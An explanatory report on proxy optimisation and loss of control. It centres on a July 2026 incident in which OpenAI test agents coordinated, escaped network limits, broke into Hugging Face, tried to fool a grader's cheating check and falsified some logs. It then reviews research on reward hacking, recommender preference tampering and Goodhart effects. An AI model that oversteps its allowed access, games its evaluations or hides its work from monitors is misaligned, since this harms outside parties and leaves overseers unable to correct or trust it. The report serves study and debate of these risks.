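# When AI systems that optimise a proxy cause unintended effects on people, and whether that is loss of control

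## Basic terms, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An AI system optimises a proxy when it searches for actions that raise a measurable quantity, the proxy, which stands in for the intended goal, meaning what the people who set up the system want but cannot measure directly. A news feed may rank posts by how likely people are to click on them, since nobody can measure how much good a post did its reader. A hospital may rank patients by what their care will probably cost, as a rough guide to how ill they are. Often the proxy and the goal rise together, which makes the proxy an easy and useful substitute. When they don't, a system that searches hard enough can find ways to raise the proxy that do nothing for the goal, and some of those ways change the lives of people who didn't ask for them.

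People who study AI risk disagree about whether such a system is out of human control, partly because they use "loss of control" to mean different things. Some reserve it for machines that seize power and that nobody can stop, while others also apply it to much smaller and shorter failures. They all mean that people can no longer steer something, but they differ on what that is, whose steering counts and how long the failure has to last.

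Most of the terms in this report come from a case in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. No person had told them to. Within a day of the news, experts disagreed about what to call it. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI and a group of outside researchers have since published long reports on it.

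### A test with impossible tasks

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software and other tools. It runs a program, reads the result and tries something else, and can continue for days if its budget allows. The agents in this case ran on two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, and a research model of similar size that OpenAI kept in-house. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and working with other agents, among other things. The research model did most of the damage, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on it. Both models write out their reasoning as text while they work. Every claim about what these agents believed or wanted rests on that text and on the messages they sent.

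The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each one gives the agent a piece of software with a security weakness, and the agent passes by using the weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI runs tests like this before it releases a model, to learn what the model can do and therefore which safeguards it needs. The intended goal, as OpenAI described it in a technical report published on 26 August, was to find out whether a model can discover and exploit the weakness itself, rather than get the answer some other way. The proxy was the number of correct flags, which is good evidence of that skill only if the agent used it to get them.

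Some of the tasks had no solution, or at least none of the intended kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, put the number that none of its models had ever answered correctly at 198, or 22% of the test. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If so, more tasks should have gone unsolved. Presumably the models obtained some of the flags by another route, in which case the score was already becoming a less accurate measure of the skill before the break-in. OpenAI had not meant to include impossible tasks, but it gave some of the agents far larger budgets for working on them than any customer gets.

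Proxies had also shaped these models earlier, in training. In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task and receives a number, the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the program to make whatever earned a high reward more likely. The reward is a proxy because developers want a model that does the task well and properly, but they can only compute whether the output passes a check. After the break-in, OpenAI's staff reviewed old training runs and found a case in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and handed in the copy. In its reasoning, it briefly considered whether this was allowed, then continued: "We just need solve. Fine." The copy matched, so the agent got its reward, and training made that sort of conduct more likely.

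Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in ways that defeat the intended goal. It requires no ill will. Optimisation searches for the actions that most increase a given quantity, so it has no reason to favour honest work over a shortcut that increases the quantity just as much. OpenAI has dealt with reward hacking for about a decade and says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen. But it also found in its review that more elaborate kinds, such as probing systems that an agent should not have touched, grew more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. In some of those cases the intended tools were missing or broken, and agents that found a way round the problem were rewarded. The ExploitGym runs in July were tests, not training, so the agents already had the habits they showed there.

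### From the first notes to the disclosure

The trouble began on 8 May, two months before the break-in, when an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that required online files. Its environment had no internet access, which accidentally made the task impossible, and the agent spent a long time looking for a way around the problem. On 12 May another agent was missing a file it needed and left a note in an internal software service that many agents shared, asking any agent with the file to upload it. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone, but others found such notes and left their own, and the service became what the company's staff later called a message board. By late May some agents had also broken the rules by reaching the open internet, and a team inside OpenAI had noticed both this and the message board.

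On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board and moving through the internal network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted this among several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The activity continued for another week, until the volume of agent traffic knocked out the shared service on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage the next day found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the message board. The leaders of the response did not understand what the board had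 been, or why it mattered that agents were talking to each other. Testing resumed on 7 July.

The run that staff let continue on 27 June was not the one that reached Hugging Face, so their decision did not leave a break-in running. But OpenAI missed a chance to work out, two weeks ahead, that agents it thought of as separate had begun to pool their work.

The July batch had tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July one of them, stuck on an impossible task, posted a request for help on a board where other agents could see it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 had taken part and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks that came up on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. Agents took on different jobs, and a few of them handed out assignments to hundreds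 of others. They got past the limits on their internet access again. Between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, and during the busiest stretch more than nine in ten of the agents active on the board took part.

The attack weakened early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Detection by OpenAI staff had little to do with the attack's decline.

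Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unusually automated attacker had got into its systems, and it went to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI, a customer, got in touch the next day to ask whether any of its data had been affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity inside its own network, where agents were by then gaining control of part of its research infrastructure. Its staff began stopping the test that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI had taken nine days from the start of the break-in to learn that its own agents were behind it. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" when it disclosed its part on 21 July.

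The agents did real but limited damage. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, obtained passwords, keys and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other outside services, two of them only to read. At OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. As of late July, Hugging Face had found no sign that anyone had altered the models it offers to the public.

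The ExploitGym score counted flags, so a stolen repository at another company neither raised nor lowered it. The harm to Hugging Face was therefore a side effect, which is a change in the world that the proxy does not measure and nobody asked for. The term does not imply an accident here, since the agents broke in on purpose, as a means to something else. The harm was a side effect relative to what the people who set the test had asked for and what their score measured.

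OpenAI was the operator, meaning the company or body that runs a system and can change or stop it. It seems to have had the power to stop the agents throughout. Once staff used that power, they shut down every workload on that family of research models by 23 July, except for one little-used copy that they found and shut down on the 29th. They ended all training and use of the main model on the 25th. Between 11 and 19 July, the company did not know there was anything to stop. In June it had some of that knowledge and judged that it did not need to act. Not knowing and deciding not to act are different failures, and much of the later argument about control (and of the official inquiries, which began with state attorneys general in August) is about how much weight to give each.

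### What the August reports found

OpenAI and a group of outside researchers each published a report on the break-in on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside one 91. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, wrote the outside report with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a group that works on keeping AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer, one of which the company had asked them to add. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. Their review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how good the company's safeguards were, so OpenAI's own account is the main one on both points.

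Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer checked for cheating. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to get test solutions "directly from Hugging Face's production database", but Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents already had a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Some of the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a correct flag would not be enough, because the scorer would also check whether an agent had obtained it in the intended way. From then on, the agents put most of their effort into misleading that check.

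The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and they looked closely at 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 of these agents, and an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts in 89. When they sorted the agents by main motive, around 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and around 30% in solutions and records. These categories overlap, since a record of another agent's test run might contain both an answer and a clue to the grading. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did the sorting. Wijk and colleagues said that they had not checked this part of the analysis carefully and that the model often made mistakes. Still, the message board supports the classification, and OpenAI's August post also says that agents kept working on Hugging Face for days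 after they had the flags. The technical report of the same date is closer to the older account of stolen solutions, but the outside account is better supported on this point.

Early press accounts were also wrong that the break-in raised the agents' scores. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME on 24 July, reported that the agents had obtained information "that helped them score higher". In its August post, OpenAI wrote that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". This was because OpenAI's in-house version of the scorer checked only the flag and lacked the second check that the agents spent days trying to fool. An agent that had submitted its improperly obtained flag on the first evening would have passed.

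The agents were trying to satisfy a proxy that they had inferred from a paper and that was stricter than the real one. A laxer test is not necessarily safer, though. If the agents had known how crude the real scorer was, they might well have left Hugging Face alone, but OpenAI would then have received passing scores on tasks that nobody can pass, and a false picture of what its model could do. The damage would have been to the intended goal, and much harder to see.

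The transcripts show that many of the agents regarded their work as cheating, although Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the models may not have. The agents had been instructed to use only the intended weakness and warned that they would fail otherwise, and they often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face lay outside the task. Some declined to take part, and one wrote of the break-in, "clearly unethical. We won't." Far more often, agents raised the objection and carried on anyway. One acknowledged that it was going out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the whole set, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to tell a human, and none of those agents did.

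The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they often worked around automated security checks. Both reports found little sign that they tried to deceive people. The reports agree less on how far the agents got in deceiving the scorer. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts OpenAI had given them. These all appeared to be small trials, but the researchers said they might have missed subtler falsification.

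Some agents acted in ways that pursuing their own score does not explain. Several gave up their own chance of passing to run a risky experiment for the others. One of them, with a large budget still unspent, hesitated under pressure from the board and then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained the research model to collaborate through an official tool, and that the habit spread to settings without the tool. That seems plausible, though the outside team did not get to test it. If this is right, the group was working to fool the scorer, but an individual agent might have been acting on another agent's request, so the proxy explains the group's overall aim better than it explains each step.

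In its defence, OpenAI also said it had deliberately left off many of the safeguards that surround its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In an experiment after the event, the tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when the same kind of test ran inside ChatGPT's usual set-up. OpenAI also had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because staff had tuned this version with hindsight on the same behaviour. Even so, the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing, so a monitor would not have needed to be very sophisticated to detect it.

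### Wake-up call, or a system that did as it was asked

People began arguing over what to call the incident before most of these facts were public. On 22 July Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, spoke to Stokel-Walker (2026) for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, an article in Scientific American. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said. "It's not gone rogue." In his view, the system had met an obstacle and cheated its way round it, and whoever had allowed it to get that far had been slightly reckless.

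Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, took the opposite view in the same article. He accepted the word "rogue" if it meant conduct far from what OpenAI had intended, not a model with malicious aims of its own. He said breaking into another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. Two days later, in TIME, he called the incident an important wake-up call about loss of control of powerful AI systems and security at the companies that build them. He asked what people should expect of much stronger models if nobody could contain one at this level.

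The August reports weaken Woodward's first sentence. The agents had not done what they were asked, since the instructions ruled out other routes to the flag and the agents' reasoning shows that they had noticed the limit. (As Forlini pointed out, OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, so the wording rests on the outside investigators' summary.) His second sentence holds up better. Nobody has found an aim in those transcripts that reached much beyond the test and the other agents taking it. If going rogue means rebelling, the agents did not go rogue. Hobbhahn had already accepted that, so he and Woodward largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether a system can be out of control while it is still trying to pass a test.

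OpenAI has described the break-in in different ways. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first called it "a significant security incident", in a statement quoted by Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. On a podcast he called it "an extremely sci-fi cyber incident", as Forkast reported. On another, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the Hugging Face hack is a reminder*, he called it a "real reminder" of what is at stake in security breaches and "loss of control incidents", which comes close to classing it as one. The company was more careful in its August post, which called the event a "warning shot" and said models were reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control", implying that real loss of control had yet to happen. In September, Altman told Axios that he would rather argue from the pace of progress than from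 this one incident (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, also called it "a major warning shot". By definition, a warning shot comes before the thing it warns of, whether that is a takeover by AI systems or something less.

The disagreement over terms reflects four views of what losing control means. On the first, the term applies only when people cannot recover control or could do so only at enormous sacrifice. On the second, loss of control is a matter of degree, so nine days in which OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing can count as a small or brief loss. On the third, people other than the operator lose control when they can no longer achieve their own goals, whether or not the operator has lost control of the system. On the fourth, a company that chose the proxy, ran the system and could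 have switched it off was in control throughout and is responsible for what the system did.

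## How optimising a proxy finds strategies that affect people

All four views must account for side effects, which a system can cause without malfunctioning. A system searching for higher scores can deplete something the proxy leaves out, change the people whose behaviour the proxy measures, or act on whatever produces the score, such as a grader or a competitor. Theorists have built small mathematical models of most of these effects. The models show precisely why a system would cause them, but are a much less reliable guide to how often real systems do.

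### When the proxy leaves something out

Suppose the designers of a news feed want it to entertain and inform readers. The feed has 100 units of space, with a units going to entertainment and b to information, so a + b = 100. Each additional unit of either adds less value than the one before, so let the true value of the feed be √a + √b. The designers can measure only a, and they use it as the proxy.

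| a (the proxy) | b | True value, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the feed starts at a = 20, optimisation raises the true value, as the designers hoped, until a reaches 50. After that, each gain in the proxy lowers the true value. At 80, the proxy is four times its starting value and the true value is back where it started. At 100, the feed informs nobody and the true value has dropped to 10. The system behaves the same way before and after 50, so the good early results are poor evidence that it is safe to continue.

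Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved general versions of this. In their model, a person values any number of attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot acts on that world, but a shared limit (attention, money, screen space) stops it from raising every attribute at once, and each attribute has a minimum level. The robot is given a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and it raises the proxy step by step as far as it can. Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

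Ending at the floor may be tolerable. In the feed example, b cannot fall below zero, and the true value never falls below 10. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no such limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, so that no amount of one attribute makes up for the endless loss of another. (Formally, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every u.) Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must have a low enough floor. For any level of welfare, a low enough floor guarantees that optimising any incomplete proxy, by any method, ends below that level. If the first condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that avoids the guaranteed loss.

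Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the condition to hold. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the extra value it gives the person per unit of the shared resource it uses. In the example, when a is 20, one more unit of a adds about 0.11 to the true value and removes about 0.06 through b. When a is 80, it adds about 0.06 and removes about 0.11. The paper shows that the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, values and costs simply add together, and the cost of a further unit never becomes negligible. The paper's own example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of these as the proxy, and each time the person ended up worse off than at the start.

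Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer two remedies. The first is to have the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, if it can, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. In the two-attribute feed this would be safe but useless, because the feed is full and *a* can rise only if *b* falls. In a larger world the robot would have to avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second remedy is to check on the robot at intervals and change the proxy. This alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, since a destructive enough robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore add the assumption that the robot wastes nothing and cuts an omitted attribute only where the proxy benefits. A person can then put the most sensitive attributes into the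 proxy, let the robot run briefly and repeat the process, and every step is an improvement. In the example, the person would have the robot raise *a* to 50 and then stop. Using both remedies together leads to the best state available.

The requirements of this second remedy look a lot like human control in the ordinary sense. Someone must be able to see the state of every attribute, including those outside the proxy. The robot must not change the world faster than people can react, and it must not interfere when they change the proxy. The guarantee depends on avoiding delays like the nine days OpenAI took to learn what its agents were doing at Hugging Face.

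The basic version of the model leaves out the fact that companies change their proxies. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how platforms switched their proxy from clicks to watch time. On one account, they switched because clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, while people who kept watching had presumably found something they wanted. Watch time is a better proxy but still incomplete, because it doesn't distinguish viewing that people regret from viewing they enjoy. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that behaviour in general is a poor guide to people's second-order desires, meaning what they want to want. It cites an experiment on digital addiction in which 78% of participants set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, even without an incentive.

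A proxy can also go wrong when nothing competes for a shared resource. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Two papers formalise it by treating the proxy as the true goal plus some discrepancy, and harder optimisation as selecting only cases whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates cases in which the average value of the goal climbs to its maximum from cases in which it stalls below the maximum ("weak") or falls to its minimum ("strong"). According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on how common very large discrepancies are compared with very good results. If they are rare by comparison, a high score still indicates a good result. As they become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, because the top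 scores increasingly belong to the largest errors. For example, the most-clicked video out of a million may be the one with the most dishonest title. Designers therefore need to know how the extreme cases behave, but they have usually seen very few of them.

### When people are part of what the system can change

In the models so far, the system moves resources while people's wants stay fixed. A feed can also change what people want. For example, a feed might show a user one item in each of ten rounds and count clicks. The user clicks on bland items 50% of the time. They click on provocative items only 40% of the time at first, but seeing one raises the rate to 80%. On average, ten bland items get 5 clicks, while ten provocative ones get 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6.

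A system that looks one round ahead picks the bland item, because 50% beats 40%. One that looks ten rounds ahead picks the provocative item, because the small loss in the first round is outweighed by the gains in the other nine. Two rounds would be enough, since the totals are then 1.2 clicks against 1.0. The system can find this strategy without being told that tastes can change, as it needs only a score that adds up clicks over several rounds and enough trial and error to find out what raises the total.

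*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about when a system gains by changing a person's state of mind. It covers a simplified case in which the person can be in one of two states, a known action moves them from the first to the second, and they cannot go back. If the best long-run average score is higher after the move than without it (for example, 0.8 rather than 0.5), a system that looks far enough ahead will always score higher by making the move. The paper's example is Bob, a man who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The system loses 100 points by showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one, so the strategy produces a net gain from the third step.

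No planning horizon is safe against every kind of influence, and even a short one can encourage clickbait, as the same paper shows. A misleading headline wins a click now but reduces the user's trust in the platform later. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses the headline every time, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. This was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

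Making a system short-sighted is also harder than it sounds. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they will later receive. A recommender that developers grade on predicting clicks can raise its score by getting better at predicting or by making its users more predictable, for example by driving away those who are hard to predict. In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does it. An incentive can be present but hidden, for instance because the learner never sees the later effects of what it does.

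Krueger and colleagues tested how well such incentives stay hidden with a small game that a learner plays against its own previous move. A learner that defects gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. If it values only the present round, it should always defect. That is the desired result here, because cooperating would mean that the learner had started to give up points now for more later. Ordinary learners passed the test, except that Q-learning, a standard method, failed in three of five runs. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. With this loop, large populations often cooperated. Each learner was as short-sighted as before and the scoring had not changed, but the outer loop kept whichever learners had happened to do well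 over time.

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own investment. This largely worked in the small tests but not in their simulated news service, where the outer loop made users' interests drift faster and further. They note that they had built drift into that simulation, so the result concerns how much an outer loop adds to it.

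*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines how a recommender that optimises long-term engagement affects users' political opinions. It defines "user tampering" as a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions to increase that engagement. Tampering is learnable if the system can affect users' later preferences and gain by doing so, but showing this does not show that the system exploits it. The system exploits tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations did not affect preferences.

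Their simulation offered each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing right-wing articles made such a user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this effect, in simplified form, from research on social media. The program first worked out which side the user was on. For roughly the second quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and right-wing users mostly articles from the opposing side, which they rarely clicked on. Then it switched to articles from their own side, which they were now more likely to click on. It showed centrist articles throughout to the centrist user, whom nothing in the simulation could polarise.

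The manipulation earned only about as many clicks as a crude rule that recommended at random for a third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. But when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the program, it kept learning the polarising strategy.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated how this can harm users. A long-sighted recommender scored 7.49 for engagement and a short-sighted one 5.71. When the researchers judged the same recommendations by the preferences users had started with, the long-sighted system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The long-sighted system engaged users more, but with content that had no value by their original preferences. When the researchers penalised it for moving preferences away from where they began or would naturally have gone, its score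 by the original preferences rose to 6.21 and its engagement fell to 5.28. They call this loss of engagement slight, but it is a drop of about 30% and leaves the system below even the short-sighted one, so a company that depends on engagement would probably not accept it unprompted. They also say that they chose a set-up in which the long-sighted system would act on its incentive, so the simulation cannot show how common such behaviour is.

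*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system can shift someone's preferences, both in one step and in total, instead of using a penalty. Any such limit needs a baseline for how the person would have changed anyway, and a view about which changes are welcome. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each either still rewarded unwanted influence or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing. More data would not remove the difficulty, because Bob before his conversion and Bob after it disagree about whether it was good for him, and a designer has to decide whose opinion counts.

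### Whether real recommenders look that far ahead

Much of this concerns systems that plan over many steps, usually through reinforcement learning, and sources disagree about how many feeds work that way. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that major platforms, including Facebook, had already begun to integrate reinforcement learning. The 2022 simulation paper likewise described long-term optimisation as a growing trend. But in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe reinforcement learning for recommendation as "largely experimental" and not yet widely deployed. They say the usual design still estimates how likely a user is to engage with each item and puts the likeliest at the top. These accounts could both be right if platforms have run many trials but put few of the systems fully into service. Even so, the 2026 paper makes it seem less likely that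 ordinary feeds have been running ten-round strategies on their users.

A company can still select for long-term results, even if each version of its recommender optimises only for short-term ones. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) describes recommenders as the product of a selection process that involves thousands of engineers and favours systems that raise metrics such as daily active users. If a company tests several short-term optimisers for some months and keeps the one that retains the most users, it is doing by hand roughly what Krueger's outer loop did automatically. This is an inference from how the loop works, and none of these papers shows it happening inside a real company.

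A short-sighted system can also change people without any incentive to do so. De Pasquale and colleagues give a simple model in which each user has an opinion between 0 and 1. The recommender shows content at 1 to users above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, and each item moves the user's opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards it. If each item closes a tenth of the remaining gap, two users who start almost in agreement, at 0.55 and 0.45, are at about 0.84 and 0.16 after ten items. The recommender only matched each user's current taste. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition this is not exploitation, because the recommender would have followed the same rule if opinions never moved.

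The ten-round feed has the same weakness. Suppose a system looking one round ahead shows one provocative item by accident. The user's click rate for such items is now 80%, so the system chooses them from then on. Something similar can happen on real platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a recommender learned from behaviour that the platform's own moderation campaign had prompted. The platform became more engaging, which nobody had intended.

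The weakest part of all these models is probably how they represent people. De Pasquale and colleagues assume that users engage only with content they agree with, but concede that real users also engage with content that offends or enrages them. Most of the models also treat users as passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their own tastes. Under certain conditions, the recommendations then have no direct long-run effect on those people's opinions.

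Carvalho simulated a network of people who either cooperate with their contacts or cheat them. People ask for a new contact only when their current one cheats, so a recommender can get more requests by introducing them to cheats. Recommenders that maximised this form of engagement generally left the network worse off than ones that aimed at cooperation, though not always. Competition between recommenders generally helped.

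### When the system can act on its score, or on a rival

The process that turns a system's actions into a score is part of the world, so the system can sometimes affect it. In reward-function tampering, a system changes how its own reward is calculated. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish this from user tampering, in which a feed leaves its reward formula unchanged but changes the users whose clicks it counts. The distinction affects which remedies can work. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering assume that the system's task is to learn a correct standard that stays the same whatever the system does. A user's tastes don't fit this assumption, because the feed can change them.

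One remedy that might also work here is to model a user's tastes at the outset and reward the system for the clicks that this model predicts, so that the system would gain no reward by changing the user. But if a user later became interested in politics on their own, the system would keep choosing posts for someone with no such interest. To fix that, developers would need to distinguish changes the system caused from those that would have happened anyway, which Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as an unsolved problem.

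The two kinds of tampering are harder to tell apart when people do the scoring, because the system can influence the people who judge it. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and a rating is a proxy for how good the answer was. Carroll, Foote and colleagues warn that, without special measures, this training may lead a model to get high ratings through flattery, sounding authoritative or leaving out information.

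The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to fool a check that OpenAI's scorer did not have. A system that reasons as if it can reach its scorer can harm somebody else in the attempt, even if it has no real access to the scorer.

A competitor's response can play the same part. Suppose two shops each charge a high or a low price every week. If both charge the high price, each earns 10. If both charge the low price, each earns 6. If one undercuts the other, it earns 14 and the other earns 3. A pricing program that maximises only the current week's profit always chooses the low price, because that earns more whatever the rival does. But suppose the rival starts with the high price and then copies the program's price from the week before. Over ten weeks, always charging the low price earns the program 14 + 9 × 6 = 68, and always charging the high price earns it 100. A program that maximises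 profit over the ten weeks can learn this if it has enough chances to experiment. Customers then pay the high price, even though the shops never communicate. This is the game from Krueger's test with a rival in place of the learner's own past move, and the result depends just as heavily on an assumption, in this case that the rival copies the program's price.

### Designed, accepted or discovered

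The same effect on people can come about in different ways, and the difference matters a great deal for judging who was in control. Suppose three companies run the ten-round feed. At the first, engineers design the effect by writing a rule that shows provocative items early because this makes people click more later. At the second, staff foresee the effect because they notice in a trial that users grow more responsive to provocation, and they launch the feed anyway. The third company asks only for the most clicks over ten rounds, and the system discovers the strategy by itself.

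Users of the three feeds would see much the same thing, so they couldn't tell from the feed alone which company ran it. They would need evidence about what staff chose and knew, and about how the system came to behave as it does. The third company's case changes once its analysts notice what the feed is doing and leave it running, because they have then accepted the effect too. Some effects are by-products that neither the staff nor the system selected, like the drift of opinion in De Pasquale's model.

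To tell whether an effect on people is a strategy the system discovered or a by-product, we need some notion of what the system is aiming at. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort definitions of manipulation by four features: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it has intent, whether the influence is covert and whether it is harmful. They count a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about whether it has a mind. They also discuss a stricter definition, which requires the system to foresee the result of its action. This is hard to check when the system's model of the world is encoded in millions of learned parameters.

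Behaviour is easier to test, by checking whether the system would stop provoking users if provocation no longer made them click more. A system that had discovered this strategy should drop it after retraining, while one that merely matched users' present tastes would keep following the same rule. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting tampering relies on the same comparison. In a simulation, researchers can create both conditions. On a live platform, they can't stop users from changing, so they have to use a model of the users instead, and the reliability of the result depends on that model.

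The people who set a system running are not automatically excused for an effect the system discovered itself. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable those become. They also cite an account of manipulation between humans in which someone can manipulate others without knowing it, if they have an aim and are reckless about how they reach it. The third company could fit that description if it set a ten-round target and never checked how the feed was meeting it. In 2019 it might have said that nobody could have expected the result, but that is harder to say now because researchers have been describing the mechanism in print since at least 2020.

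## The view that loss of control means no way back

On the strictest of the four views, people have lost control only when AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. This excludes most cases of a machine going wrong, because people can usually correct it. If a feed makes its users angrier than anyone wanted, for example, somebody can notice, argue about it and give the feed a different proxy.

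The best argument for drawing the line there is that most mistakes are bearable because people can correct them. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can start with a poor proxy and improve it step by step, but only if the robot doesn't interfere when the person changes it. A company with a working off switch can work on a bad proxy, but without the switch it has to live with whatever the proxy produces. Those who hold the strict view think this difference deserves its own term.

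### Five versions of the definition

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera et al., 2025) describes loss of control as a hypothetical future in which general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". It defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways. The report drew on 96 experts and an advisory panel that 30 countries helped to nominate.

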